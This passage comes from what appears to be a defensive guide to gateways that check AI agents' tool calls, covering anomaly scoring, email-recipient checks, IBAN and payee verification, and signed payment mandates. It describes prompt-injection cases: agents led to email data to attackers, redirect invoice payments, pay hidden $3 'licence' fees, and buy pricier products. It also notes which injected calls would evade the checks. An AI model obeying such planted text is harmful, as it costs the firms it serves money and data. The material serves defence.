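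Masks don't suit parameters that hold natural language, such as company names, because it has no fixed format. About a third of the text columns in Song and He's sample were of this kind, as are `payee`, `subject` and `body` in the accounts assistant. Like a schema's pattern, a mask also accepts any well-formed account number, including an attacker's, so masks mostly catch malformed calls and agents' mistakes.

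### Amounts

For amounts, the profile needs a typical value and a measure of spread. The usual choices are the mean and standard deviation, but one bad value in the log can distort both. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) give an example in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* with the measurements 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 63.1 and 6.28, where the fourth has a misplaced decimal point. That value raises the mean to 17.65 and the standard deviation to 25.41, so it is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. A common rule that flags values beyond 2.5 standard deviations would therefore miss it.

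Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead:

MAD = 1.4826 × median of |x − median(x)|

The constant makes the MAD equal the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. In the example, the median is 6.28 and the MAD is 0.044, so the bad value is more than 1,200 MADs from the median. Both measures stay reliable until about half the data are wrong, which protects the profile if the log contains a few injected payments.

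Invoice amounts have another problem, which is that they are skewed. A firm may have hundreds of small invoices and a handful of very large but legitimate ones. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, warn that people who assume a bell curve for lognormal data, whose logarithms follow one, will typically find outliers that aren't real. The remedy is to measure distance on a log scale, as in a formula from *Transforming variables to central normality* (2020):

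distance = (log x − median(log X)) / MAD(log X)

Here x is the new amount and X the past amounts. On this scale, doubling an amount moves it by the same distance whether it started at £50 or £5,000.

As an example, seven invented invoices from Harlow Print are for £420, £610, £780, £950, £1,184.50, £1,320 and £1,480. A real profile should have more. The median is £950, and the MAD of the natural logarithms is 0.49. An invoice for £9,000 has a distance of 4.6, well above 3.5, a common cut-off for this kind of score. An invoice for £1,900, twice the median, has a distance of only 1.4. The check would not flag anything below about £5,200, so an attacker could still pad a bill substantially.

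Without logarithms, the same calculation flags any invoice above about £2,700, so the ordinary scale may be better for a single supplier with steady prices. The log scale is more useful when a profile covers many suppliers. Fixed charges need special treatment on either scale. If more than half the payments to a landlord are exactly £850, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. The gateway can set a minimum spread of perhaps 5%, or compare the amount with £850.

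### The novelty rate

The 2003 membership model can't express how often legitimate calls carry a new value. It treats a parameter's values either as a fixed set, where any new value is wrong, or as random, where any value is fine. Email recipients fit neither case because they come from a pool that changes slowly.

The novelty rate is the share of legitimate calls that carry a value never seen before. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate it from past data while working on German ciphers in the Second World War:

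novelty rate ≈ N1 / N

N is the number of past calls, and N1 is the number of values that occur in exactly one of them. If the assistant has sent 2,000 emails and 60 recipients appear only once, the estimated chance that the next email goes to a new recipient is 60/2,000, or 3%. A firm that sends 2,000 emails a year and holds every email to a new recipient would hold about 60 harmless emails a year, a little over one a week.

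*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains intuitively why this works. If we take one email out of the log, its recipient is missing from the rest only if that recipient occurred once. Repeating this for every email gives the share of emails whose recipient would have been new, which is N1/N.

Gale's *Good-Turing Smoothing Without Tears* uses a related ratio, 2 × N2 / N1, to help tell whether a set of values is still growing. N1 and N2 are the numbers of values that occur exactly once and exactly twice. In a closed set, most values soon occur many times and few occur only once, so the ratio is above 1. In Gale's example of Chinese words with a certain plural ending, 268 occurred once and 112 occurred twice. The ratio was 0.84, so the set was either open or much larger than the sample. If 25 of the firm's recipients appear twice, the ratio is 0.83, and the firm should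 expect new recipients indefinitely. When only a few values occur once or twice, as with forty bank accounts, the ratio is too noisy to prove much.

The estimate assumes that each call is an independent draw from the same distribution. Email violates this assumption because a new contact often gets several messages within a few days. Such a contact was new once but doesn't count towards N1, so the formula underestimates the rate. The firm can check the estimate by reading the log in date order and counting how many emails in the last three months went to someone new. This also shows whether the rate is changing, for instance because the firm has started to recruit customers by email.

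The novelty rate can also replace the hard zero in the membership model. With the logarithmic score, a new recipient at a novelty rate of 3% adds −ln 0.03, or 3.5, to the score. If only two account numbers occur exactly once in 3,000 payments, the rate for `account_number` is 0.07%, and a new account adds 7.3. A new bank account therefore counts about twice as much as a new recipient, which seems right because suppliers rarely change banks.

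### Pairs of parameters

Some injected calls contain only values that are normal by themselves, such as a £9,000 invoice from Harlow Print. If the firm's median invoice is £600 and the MAD of the logarithms is 1.2, the amount has a distance of 2.3 in the firm-wide profile but 4.6 in the supplier's own. To catch the call, the gateway has to check the amount against that supplier's own profile.

The same idea works for values from a list. For each payee, the profile stores the accounts the firm has paid and how often. A payment to Harlow Print then stands out if it goes to another supplier's account, even though both the name and the account are known. The check would also flag the poisoned transfer in Wang and colleagues' example, where the attacker supplies the account.

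Two numbers can also be unusual in combination. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the body weight and brain weight of 28 animal species on log scales. Three dinosaurs stand out because they have heavy bodies and small brains. The standard method draws an ellipse around the data from their means and covariances, but the dinosaurs stretch the ellipse so much that they end up near its edge. A robust method fits the ellipse to the most tightly clustered part of the data, and the dinosaurs then fall clearly outside it. For a purchasing agent, the pair might be the number of items in an order and its total price.

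The five parameters of `pay_invoice` form ten pairs, and checking all of them would be a mistake, because each extra check splits the data further and adds its own false alarms. The pairs worth checking are those with a business reason behind them:

| Check | Given | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `account_number` | `payee` | A supplier rarely changes banks |
| `amount` | `payee` | Each supplier has its own price range |
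| `currency` | `payee` | A supplier usually bills in one currency |
| `attachments` | `to` | Most contacts receive only certain kinds of file |

Related values can also appear in different calls. After paying Harlow Print, the assistant should send the payment notice to the same company. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns such rules from normal runs. It uses only each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls, all of which a gateway can record. It first checks whether the order fits earlier runs and then whether the contents of successive calls make sense together. In one example, an agent at a clinic reads that a patient has foot pain and refers them to the ear, nose and throat department. The order of calls is normal, but the referral doesn't match the symptom.

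Liu and colleagues tested the detector on two simulated workplaces, a clinic and a purchasing department, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. It reached F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of abnormal runs that a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. The results are encouraging, but the researchers built the benchmark themselves, and real workplaces are probably less orderly.

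Rules about sequences can also produce more false alarms than rules about single values. In their 2005 version, Kruegel and colleagues added a model of the order in which visitors used a site's programs. It flagged 9,106 of the 713,500 requests at TU Vienna as abnormal, or 1.3%. The membership model flagged 370 values and the structure model 98. A gateway can limit these false alarms by checking only a few specific links, such as whether the payment notice goes to the supplier the agent has just paid.

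## Checking email recipients

Checking the recipients of an agent's emails can catch messages sent to the wrong address by mistake, as well as data theft. People made this mistake long before agents did. In the last quarter of 2024, misdirected email was the data security incident that organisations reported most often to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, making up 21% of the total, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025).

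### Cleaning the address

The gateway first puts each address into a standard form, because otherwise one person can count as several recipients. A recipient often comes as a display name followed by the real address:

`Harlow Print Billing <records@mail-store.example>`

Mail software delivers to the address and ignores the name, so the gateway should test only the address. The name is still useful evidence. Here a familiar name appears with an address that Harlow Print has never used, so the gateway should flag the mismatch.

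Next, the gateway converts the address to lower case. Domain names are not case-sensitive, and hardly any servers treat `Billing@` and `billing@` as different mailboxes, though the email standards allow it. The gateway also removes any tag after a plus sign, so that a new tag doesn't look like a new recipient. Many providers ignore these tags, so `billing+may@harlowprint.example` usually reaches the same mailbox as `billing@harlowprint.example`. Some servers do treat the tag as part of the name, so the gateway should change only its own copy of the address and let the tool use the original.

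Lookalike characters, by contrast, should stay as written when the gateway first looks up an address. The domain `harlowpr1nt.example`, with a digit in place of the letter i, may belong to a stranger, and "correcting" the digit before the lookup would make the stranger look like a known contact. After the lookup, the gateway should make a copy of the address in which every lookalike becomes one standard character. If the address is new as written but the copy matches a known contact, it is more suspicious than an ordinary new address, because real new contacts rarely resemble old ones so closely. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for text characters, publishes a table of lookalikes that software can use for this conversion.

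### From coarse tests to fine ones

The gateway can then run five checks on the address. The table shows the results for a normal payment notice, sent as a reply to the supplier's invoice, and for the injected email from the running example.

| Question | billing@harlowprint.example | records@mail-store.example |
|---|---|---|
| Is it inside the firm? | No | No |
| Has the firm written to this domain? | Yes | No |
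| Has the firm written to this address? | Yes | No |
| Has this employee written to it? | Yes | No |
| Is it already in this thread? | Yes | No |

The first question is little help in checking an accounts assistant's emails, because the assistant writes mostly to suppliers. It might be the only test the firm needs for an agent that handles staff holidays.

The next three questions overlap, because an address at a new domain is always a new address, and a new address is always new to the employee. The gateway should therefore score only the first "no" among them, so that it doesn't count the same fact more than once.

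The gateway needs to compare the registered part of each domain, so that `mail.harlowprint.example` and `harlowprint.example` count as the same. Software usually finds this part with the Public Suffix List, a shared list of the endings under which people can register names. Keeping only the last two parts of each name would reduce every `.co.uk` domain to `co.uk`.

An address should count as known only if the firm has written to it, because anyone can send the firm an email, including the attacker. The thread test has the same problem, because if the agent is replying to the attacker's message, the attacker is already in the thread. Being in the thread should count in an address's favour only if someone at the firm added it. The test is more useful for spotting addresses from outside the thread. For example, it is odd for the agent to add a second supplier to a conversation with Harlow Print,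 even though the firm knows both companies.

### New domains against new addresses

In the earlier example, 60 of the 2,000 emails went to recipients who appeared only once, so the estimated novelty rate was 3%, or about 60 harmless emails held a year. If only 12 domains appeared once, the estimated rate for domains would be 0.6%, and a rule that holds every email to a new domain would stop about 12 harmless emails a year.

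The 48 emails a year that account for the difference go to new people at companies the firm already deals with, and nearly all are harmless. But the domain rule misses any attacker with an address at a known domain. Public mail providers are the worst case. If the firm has ever written to a plumber who uses Gmail, `gmail.com` is a known domain and every Gmail address passes.

A sensible compromise applies the domain rule to company domains and the address rule to public email providers. If 20 of the 60 one-off addresses are at public providers the firm has written to before, the combined rule holds 32 emails a year, or 1.6%. It still misses emails sent to the wrong person at the right company, such as a price list meant for a supplier's accounts department but sent to its sales team.

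### Copies, attachments and the injected email

When an email has several recipients, the gateway should score each one and use the most suspicious score. If it averaged the scores, one stranger among twenty colleagues would barely change the result. The gateway should also profile the number of recipients, because an email to fifty people is suspicious if the assistant always writes to one or two.

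The `send_email` tool in the running example has no field for open copies (cc) or blind copies (bcc), which the other recipients can't see. The simplest protection is to leave both fields out. If a tool has them, every address in them should get the same tests as the addresses in `to`. In *Information Leak Detection in Financial E-mails Using Mail Pattern Analysis*, Kalyan and Chandrasekaran regard a blind copy to any address as usually suspicious, especially with an attachment. That was a judgement about bank employees in 2007, and some firms now send a blind copy of every message to their customer database. A profile would soon include that address as normal and still flag others.

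The gateway can record the file type and total size of attachments. Most official attachments in Kalyan and Chandrasekaran's sample were about 50 kilobytes, and very few exceeded 150. Files have grown since, but one agent's attachments probably still vary little in size. Total size is a better measure than the number of files because a single archive can contain a whole mailbox.

The next table shows the logarithmic score, −ln *p*, for the injected email. The profile is invented, and the values of *p* for body length and number of attachments come from the Chebyshev formula.

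| Field | Profile | Injected email | *p* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `to` | 0.6% of emails go to a new domain | New domain | 0.006 | 5.1 |
| `subject` | 1% of emails are forwards | Forward | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| `body` | Mean 60 words, standard deviation 30 | 9,200 words | 0.00001 | 11.4 |
| `attachments` | Mean 1 file, standard deviation 1 | 31 files | 0.001 | 6.8 |

The total is about 28, compared with 0.04 for the normal payment notice. Adding the scores inflates the total somewhat, because it treats the fields as independent when long emails tend to have more attachments. The inflation hardly matters here because every field is so far from normal.

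However, about 23 of the 28 points come from how much the attacker tries to steal. If the injected email contained only one supplier's details in 50 words, under an ordinary subject line, it would score 5.1, all from the new domain. A harmless first email from the firm to a new supplier would get the same score, so no threshold can separate the two. The firm must either hold both or let both go.

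Later tool calls can add evidence. Sequeira and colleagues point out that forwarding an email and then deleting it is unusual, and may mean that an attacker is removing the traces. The forwarded copy has already been sent by then, but with an alert at the deletion, the firm would at least learn about the theft while the original still exists.

### Research on misaddressed email

The idea of checking recipients against a sender's history dates from Carvalho and Cohen's *Preventing Information Leaks in Email* (2007). They used messages from Enron, the energy company whose internal mail became public during a fraud investigation. For each of 20 employees, they trained a detector on the oldest 90% of sent mail, along with received mail. They then added one wrong recipient to each of the newest messages. They usually picked a contact whose address began with the same three letters as a real recipient's,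 to imitate a mail program that completes an address wrongly.

The detector had to name the wrong recipient in each message. Its success depended on what information it used:

| Information | Wrong recipient found |
|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 41% |
| Text of the message | 56% |
| Text, and which recipients usually appear together | 75% |
| Text, and how often the sender and recipient correspond | 80% |
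| All of these, and whether a similar address fits the text better | 81% |

Simple counts of past messages produced most of the improvement, which is encouraging for a gateway that stores little else.

The detector then failed on two real mistakes, which Carvalho and Cohen found by searching the Enron mail for apologies. In 100 attempts at each, it never identified the mistaken address. Neither address had appeared in the sender's earlier mail, whereas every wrong recipient in the training data had come from the sender's address book. When they also trained the detector on unfamiliar addresses, it found the first mistake about 90% of the time. It found the second 25% of the time, the best possible result using only the sender's earlier mail, because that message had four unfamiliar recipients and only one was wrong. The change also lowered the score on the artificial mistakes from 81% to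 76%. A detector trained on one kind of error can evidently miss another, and an attacker's address is more like the unfamiliar addresses than the autocomplete errors.

Every test message contained a mistake, so the experiment didn't measure false alarms. Zilberman, Shabtai and Rokach measured them on 17 Enron mailboxes in *Analyzing Group Communication for Preventing Data Leakage via Email*. Their baseline compared each new email with the sender's earlier correspondence with that recipient. It caught 94.6% of the wrong recipients they had planted from the sender's contacts, but also flagged 39.8% of legitimate contacts. At that rate, a firm that sends 2,000 emails a year to one recipient each could get around 800 false alarms. The baseline also flagged every recipient it had no history for, whether or not the recipient was correct.

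To check those unfamiliar recipients, Zilberman and colleagues grouped people by the topics they write about, so that two employees on the same project would count as connected even if they had never corresponded. This caught 51% of the wrong recipients and flagged 40% of the right ones, which is only slightly better than flagging people at random. Comparing the text of emails therefore looks like a poor way to decide which of an agent's emails to hold. The rule for new addresses would cause far fewer false alarms, though it could not catch a wrong recipient the firm already knows.

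Kalyan and Chandrasekaran had even less information, because their clients would not release the text or the recipients' addresses. They used 17 attributes, including the time of day, the type and size of attachments, whether the email was copied to others, and whether the recipient's address was personal or official. Their data were 554 real emails, of which 70 broke the institutions' rules. They report an accuracy close to 92%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 87% of the time. In cross-validation, where the detector is tested on emails left out of its training, the better of their two methods caught 75% of violations and flagged 2.4% of clean emails. However, one attribute was a person's judgement of whether the email was private or official. Without it, the method caught 63% of violations and flagged 2.8% of clean emails. This is still respectable for a detector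 that doesn't use the message text, although 70 violations is a small sample.

The largest trial took place in Gmail. Roth, Barenholz and colleagues (2011), in *Suggesting (More) Friends Using the Implicit Social Graph*, describe a feature called "Got the wrong Bob?", which millions of people used. It removes one recipient from the list and predicts who else belongs with the rest. If the removed person isn't among the predictions but someone with a similar name is, Gmail asks whether the user meant that person instead. The predictions give more weight to groups with whom the user has been in close contact:

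closeness = *w* × Σ (1/2)^(*a*/*λ*) over sent emails + Σ (1/2)^(*a*/*λ*) over received emails

Here *a* is the age of each email, *λ* is the half-life and *w* is the extra weight for sent mail. With a half-life of 90 days, an email from today counts as 1 and an email from a year ago as 0.06. A gateway could use the same formula to treat a contact from years ago as less familiar than one from last week. It should drop the second sum, which counts received mail, because strangers can increase it by emailing the firm.

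The feature made suggestions for only about 1% of messages, and users accepted at least part of the suggestion in almost 90% of those cases. Such precision is rare in this field, but it depends on comparing a recipient with others on the same message, and over 80% of Gmail messages had only one recipient. The feature also works only when there is a similar-looking contact to suggest, so it would often miss an attacker's address even in a group email.

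### What mail systems do now

Current mail systems mostly use simpler rules. Google (2017) introduced a warning in Gmail for replies to people outside the organisation who are neither in the user's contacts nor regular correspondents. Once the user dismisses the warning, Gmail doesn't repeat it for that recipient. The warning now also covers new messages and is on by default for organisations. Gmail treats an organisation's secondary domains as internal, and a gateway needs a similar list of the firm's own domains.

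Microsoft's *MailTips in Exchange Online* describes a wider set of warnings for Outlook. One appears when a message will leave the organisation, though administrators have to switch it on. Another appears when a group address has more than 25 members. A gateway that reads only the tool call would treat such a group as one recipient, so it needs access to the firm's directory to count the members.

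Both companies show these warnings to a person who is writing an email. An agent that calls `send_email` has no compose window, and probably nobody is watching when the message goes out. A firm that relies on Gmail's or Outlook's warnings may lose them when it lets an agent send its email, unless the gateway runs equivalent checks.

### When the tool adds a recipient

A gateway can check the recipients in a tool call, but the tool may add others afterwards. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp was doing this. The package let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Its developer had copied Postmark's official MCP server and published the copy under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Postmark says it was not involved and had not published its server on npm.

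The first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September according to The Hacker News (2025), added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, also records the theft as starting with that version.

If the accounts assistant had used this package, its call would correctly have named only `billing@harlowprint.example`. The call would have passed every test in this section, because the server added the second recipient later. Pinning the tool's definition would not have helped either, since Koi found no change apart from the new line of code. The attack used no prompt injection, so even a model that resisted every planted instruction would have leaked just as much.

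The number of victims is uncertain. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 300 organisations were using the package, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. That would make 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. However, Koi had no direct count of users, and the same machine can download a package many times. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation, but this did not remove the copies already installed.

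A firm can reduce this risk by pinning the version of each server it runs and reading the changes before it upgrades. It can also compare the gateway's log with the mail service's own delivery log. Any recipient who appears only in the delivery log was added after the call left the gateway. Koi and Postmark both advised users to search their email logs, but a firm that compares the two logs every day would find the theft within a day instead of waiting for a security company to announce it.

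Blocking the server's connections to unfamiliar websites would probably not have stopped the copies, because a blind copy leaves through the same mail service as the original. To stop the first stolen email, the firm would have to repeat the recipient check in the mail service, which has the full list of recipients, including blind copies, before delivery.

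## Checking payment fields

In the running example, the injected payment has the right invoice number, payee, amount and currency but the wrong account number. A gateway can check more in a payment than in an email, because a payment's fields have to agree with one another and with records that the firm and its bank already hold.

### The payee's name

A thief who diverts an existing invoice has good reason not to change the supplier's name, so the name by itself rarely reveals an attack. The gateway mainly uses the name to look up the supplier's profile, which contains its usual account, price range and currency.

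"Harlow Print Ltd", "HARLOW PRINT LIMITED" and "Harlow Print" should all lead to the same profile. The gateway can convert names to lower case, remove punctuation and drop legal endings such as Ltd or GmbH, but a British company and its German subsidiary may then end up with the same name. Using a supplier number from the firm's accounting system avoids this problem.

### What an IBAN's check digits prove

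Many account numbers include check digits, which let software detect copying errors. In an IBAN they are the third and fourth characters. Take DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00, a widely used sample number. The test has three steps:

1. Move the first four characters to the end, which gives 370400440532013000DE89.
2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. D becomes 13 and E becomes 14, which gives 370400440532013000131489.
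3. Divide by 97. The IBAN is valid if the remainder is 1.

The result has 24 digits, too many for ordinary computer arithmetic, so software can divide it in pieces. It writes each remainder in front of the next few digits:

| Number to divide | Remainder |
|---|---|
| 370400440 | 23 |
| 23 5320130 | 70 |
| 70 0013148 | 38 |
| 38 9 | 1 |

Because 97 is a prime number, changing any single digit changes the remainder. If the last digit of the account were 1 instead of 0, the remainder would be 28. Swapping two different neighbouring digits also changes the remainder. A completely garbled number still has about a one in 97 chance of passing.

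The test is therefore good at catching an agent that miscopies a number from an invoice. But a remainder of 1 shows only that the number is well formed. The account may still not exist, or may not belong to the payee. A thief's real IBAN passes because the thief's bank calculated the check digits the same way. British account numbers have a comparable test, but it also needs the sort code, the six digits that identify the bank and branch.

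### A known payee with a new account

The most informative check compares the account number with the accounts the firm has previously used for that payee.

| Payee | Account | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The payee's usual one | Normal payment |
| Known | New | The supplier changed banks, or someone redirected the payment |
| Known | Another supplier's | The agent mixed up two suppliers, or two companies share an account |
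| New | New | A new supplier, or a fake invoice |
| New | Known | A supplier changed its name, or the agent misspelled it |

The second row describes the injected payment, and few honest payments look like it. If two of the firm's forty suppliers change banks in a year, a rule that holds the first payment to each changed account holds two honest payments out of 3,000. The rule for new email recipients held 32 emails out of 2,000.

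Checking payments against the firm's own supplier records may be even simpler. In the poisoned transfer described by Wang and colleagues, the stored payee record still held the right account, so a gateway that compared the payment with that record would have detected the mismatch. This works only if the agent can't edit the record. Otherwise, planted text could make the agent change the record first and then the payment.

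### The same fraud between people

Criminals were redirecting invoice payments long before AI agents made any. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls this an invoice or mandate scam. The victim means to pay a real supplier, but a criminal claims that the supplier's bank details have changed. Criminals often do this by intercepting emails or taking over an email account, so the false details can come from the supplier's real address and pass a check on the sender.

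British victims lost £41.3 million to these scams in 2025, in 2,305 cases. Businesses bore 68% of the losses, an average of about £23,000 per case, and got back only 38% of what they lost. The UK's mandatory reimbursement rules cover individuals, charities and very small businesses, so larger firms have less protection. UK Finance counts only cases in which the victim lost money, so its figures exclude stopped attempts.

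UK Finance says businesses account for a large share of losses because they regularly make large genuine payments, which makes a fraudulent one harder to spot. Checking amounts has the same problem, but a changed account number stands out whatever the size of the payment.

In a related scam, a fraudster impersonates a chief executive and often asks staff to change payment details or urgently pay a new account. Victims lost £5.6 million in 197 cases and recovered 20% of it.

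American figures are much larger but cover a broader category. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) ranks business email compromise, in which criminals use hacked or imitated business email to obtain money, as the second most costly type of internet crime. *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, a summary by the law firm Adams and Reese, reports losses of $3.046 billion from 24,768 complaints, or about $123,000 each. CyberScoop reports that bank transfers made up most of the fraud.

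These figures cover attacks on people, and nobody has published a comparable count for agents. The figures still show that the attack is profitable enough for criminals to keep using it, and an agent that reads and pays invoices does the same job as the clerks these criminals already deceive.

### Amounts

Suppose a supplier's invoices have a median of €1,200, and half of them lie within 0.25 of the median in natural log units, which means between about €935 and €1,540. Multiplying 0.25 by the usual constant of 1.4826 gives a MAD of 0.37. The log-scale formula then gives these distances for two new payments:

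| Payment | ln(payment / 1,200) | Distance in MADs | With a cut-off of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €9,500 | 2.07 | 5.6 | Flag |
| €1,900 | 0.46 | 1.2 | Pass |

With this cut-off, any amount between about €330 and €4,390 passes. The profile would catch a misplaced decimal point, but not an invoice padded by half. To catch that, the firm needs to compare the invoice with the purchase order. If the order was for €1,200, an invoice for €1,900 is wrong no matter what the supplier has charged before.

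A new supplier paid 75 times a year takes about five months to reach the roughly 30 payments that justify its own profile. Until then, the gateway can use the firm-wide profile, which catches fewer injected arguments.

### Currency, reference and date

A change in a supplier's usual currency is more suspicious if the account changes too. The gateway should convert amounts to a single currency before comparing them. Otherwise an invoice for 9,500 Swedish kronor, worth less than €1,000, looks like one for €9,500.

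The reference, here `invoice_id`, lets the gateway look up the invoice in the firm's records and compare its payee, amount and currency with those in the call.

The `pay_invoice` tool has no date field, but many payment tools let the agent schedule a transfer. For these tools, the gateway should profile the number of days between the invoice date and the payment date, which is more regular than the calendar date. If the firm normally pays Harlow Print after 28 days, a payment on the day the invoice arrives is unusual, and payment fraud often involves urgency.

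### Totals and frequency

Payments that look normal one at a time can still add up to a large loss, so the gateway should also track running totals. A limit for each payee doesn't cap the total. If the firm allows £5,000 a month per supplier, it could pay forty suppliers a total of £200,000 a month, and adding another supplier would raise that by £5,000 without anyone changing a limit. In its rules for agents, the payment company Dakota requires an overall ceiling, on either the amount or the number of payments, whenever someone adds a payee to an agent's list.

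The number of payments to each supplier is also worth tracking. If payments to a supplier are independent and average 75 a year, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, gives a 0.07% chance of seven or more in a given week. Across forty such suppliers, flagging any week with seven or more payments to one supplier would cause about 1.5 false alarms a year, while lowering the threshold to six would cause nearly eight. Invoices tend to bunch at the end of the month, so the firm should test any such rule on its own log first.

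### Requests for very small payments

Limits on payment amounts do not catch small payments. Two reports from 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* by the security company Zscaler and an article in SC Media, describe websites that request payments of $1 to $5 from agents. One site posed as the documentation for a Python library. Text that was invisible to human visitors presented a $3 developer licence as the routine way to fix an error, and the site accepted cards or cryptocurrency. Zscaler traced ten code repositories, each linking to a similar website, to the same attacker.

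To test whether agents would pay, Zscaler built one that could browse the web and make payments without real money. It told the agent to help with coding problems and ran it with 26 language models. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all four and may well do better.

Zscaler gave its agent no spending limit, but an ordinary limit would have been unlikely to block a $3 payment. Forcepoint found a $5,000 payment link on another website, and that amount would exceed many limits. The cryptocurrency wallet in the $3 attack had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so there is no evidence that an agent outside the laboratory paid the fee.

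A check on the payee still works for small sums. The accounts assistant has never paid for a developer licence, so a profile would flag the new payee whether the payment was $3 or $3,000. The check is less useful for an agent that buys from unfamiliar sellers every day. That agent might need a person to approve each new seller, or a cap on how many new sellers it can pay in a week.

### Asking the bank whose account it is

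A profile has no history for a new account, but the bank that holds the account knows who owns it. In the EU, the payer's bank now checks the payee's name with that bank through a service called verification of payee. *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) has required banks in the euro area to offer this service since 9 October 2025. Banks in EU countries outside the euro area have until July 2027, according to Mondaq's *Instant payments regulation* (2024).

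The payer enters a name and an IBAN, and the payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank. As Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains, the payee's bank gives one of four answers:

- match
- close match, in which case the payer sees the name on the account
- no match
- verification not possible

A close match covers minor differences in punctuation, word order or legal endings, according to PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments*. The payer decides whether to go ahead with the payment, even after a "no match" result.

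The UK has had a similar service, Confirmation of Payee, since 2020. British losses to invoice and mandate scams were £68.8 million that year and have since fallen by 40%. The service may have helped, but UK Finance credits investment in fraud prevention and customer education in general, and its figures can't show how much each measure contributed.

In the running example, the call names Harlow Print but gives a thief's account, so the bank should answer "no match". If the attacker had also changed the name to the account's real holder, the bank would answer "match", but the profile would flag the payee as new to the firm. The two checks therefore work well together, though neither establishes that the firm owes the payee any money.

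Legitimate payments also often fail to match. ABBL's *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg* reports that in Luxembourg's early results, 60% of checks gave a match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, while 7% were not possible. Worldline's *Verification of Payee is now live in the Eurozone* also reports 14% without a match at launch.

At that rate, a firm that held every payment without a match would hold 420 of its 3,000 payments a year. If it relied on the answer only when the account was new, it would need perhaps a dozen answers a year and would see one or two mismatches on legitimate payments. A firm that copies names from invoices may get matches more often than these averages, which include payments by consumers.

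Using an agent also changes who sees the bank's answer. The bank must run the check before the payer can authorise the transfer, whatever channel the payer uses (Better Regulation, *Article 5c Verification of the payee in the case of credit transfers*, 2024). But the rule is designed for a person who will read the warning. If the agent sends payments through software, the payment tool has to pass the bank's answer to the gateway and wait for a decision. Payers who are not consumers can waive the check (Meußer, Huertas and Siebrecht, *Verification of Payee requirements (VoP) under the EU’s Instant Payments Regulation (IPR)*). A firm that waived it to save time should reconsider before letting an agent make its payments.

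### Signed mandates

The bank can confirm who owns an account, but not whether the user wanted the payment. Signed mandates are meant to prove that the user did. Each mandate is a digital record of what the user has authorised, with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. The best-known mandate system is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and updated in April 2026.

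In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, each purchase has two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay. Both contain a hash of the same merchant-signed order, so nobody can attach the approval for one order to another. If the user is present, they approve the final order on a screen that no language model controls. If not, they sign limits in advance, and the agent later signs the order with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then use ordinary code to check the order against the limits.

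The limits available in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include the following:

| Limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| Allowed payees | The payee must be on the list |
| Amount range | The amount must lie between a minimum and a maximum |
| Budget | This payment plus all earlier ones must not exceed a total |
| Recurrence | Payments must be far enough apart, with an optional maximum number |
| Execution date | The payment must fall within a set period |

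These limits resemble the rules a gateway could learn from past payments, except that the user states them. They work from the first payment, but someone has to set them correctly. The documentation's own example gets this wrong, setting a maximum of 100.50 even though the documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents. Software that followed the definition would either reject that limit or cap payments at about one dollar.

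In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested two of the limits against orders that agents had assembled after reading misleading text from merchants. The list of allowed payees rejected all 634 payments to the wrong payee. A ceiling at the requested price rejected all 534 orders with inflated prices. These prices were 15% too high, at $401.35 instead of $349, so a ceiling of $450 would have let them all through. The ceiling also accepted all 597 orders that contained an unrequested extra item, because the total had not changed. To catch extra items, the software has to compare the order with what the merchant displayed.

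Limits also have no effect if none are set. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present sets none, and AP2's software reports no violations when the list of limits is empty. The only safeguard is then the user's approval of the final order.

Signatures also don't cover the agent's reasons for choosing a product. In another test by Louck and colleagues, false claims about stock or newer versions led agents to choose a more expensive product. The checks on signed data rejected none of the 68 resulting orders, which listed real products at their displayed prices. The researchers propose asking the user whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. This flagged all 68 orders. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product that didn't state a budget, but none of the eight that did. Stating a budget presumably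 also lets through a needlessly expensive product that fits within it.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, lists 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. It also concludes that valid signatures do not guarantee that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed at the time, so the researchers demonstrated their attacks on a system they built.

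The card networks are developing similar systems. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Agent Pay uses network tokens, which stand in for card numbers, to keep a record of agents' payments. Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, a signed record that ties a user's identity to the limits they approved.

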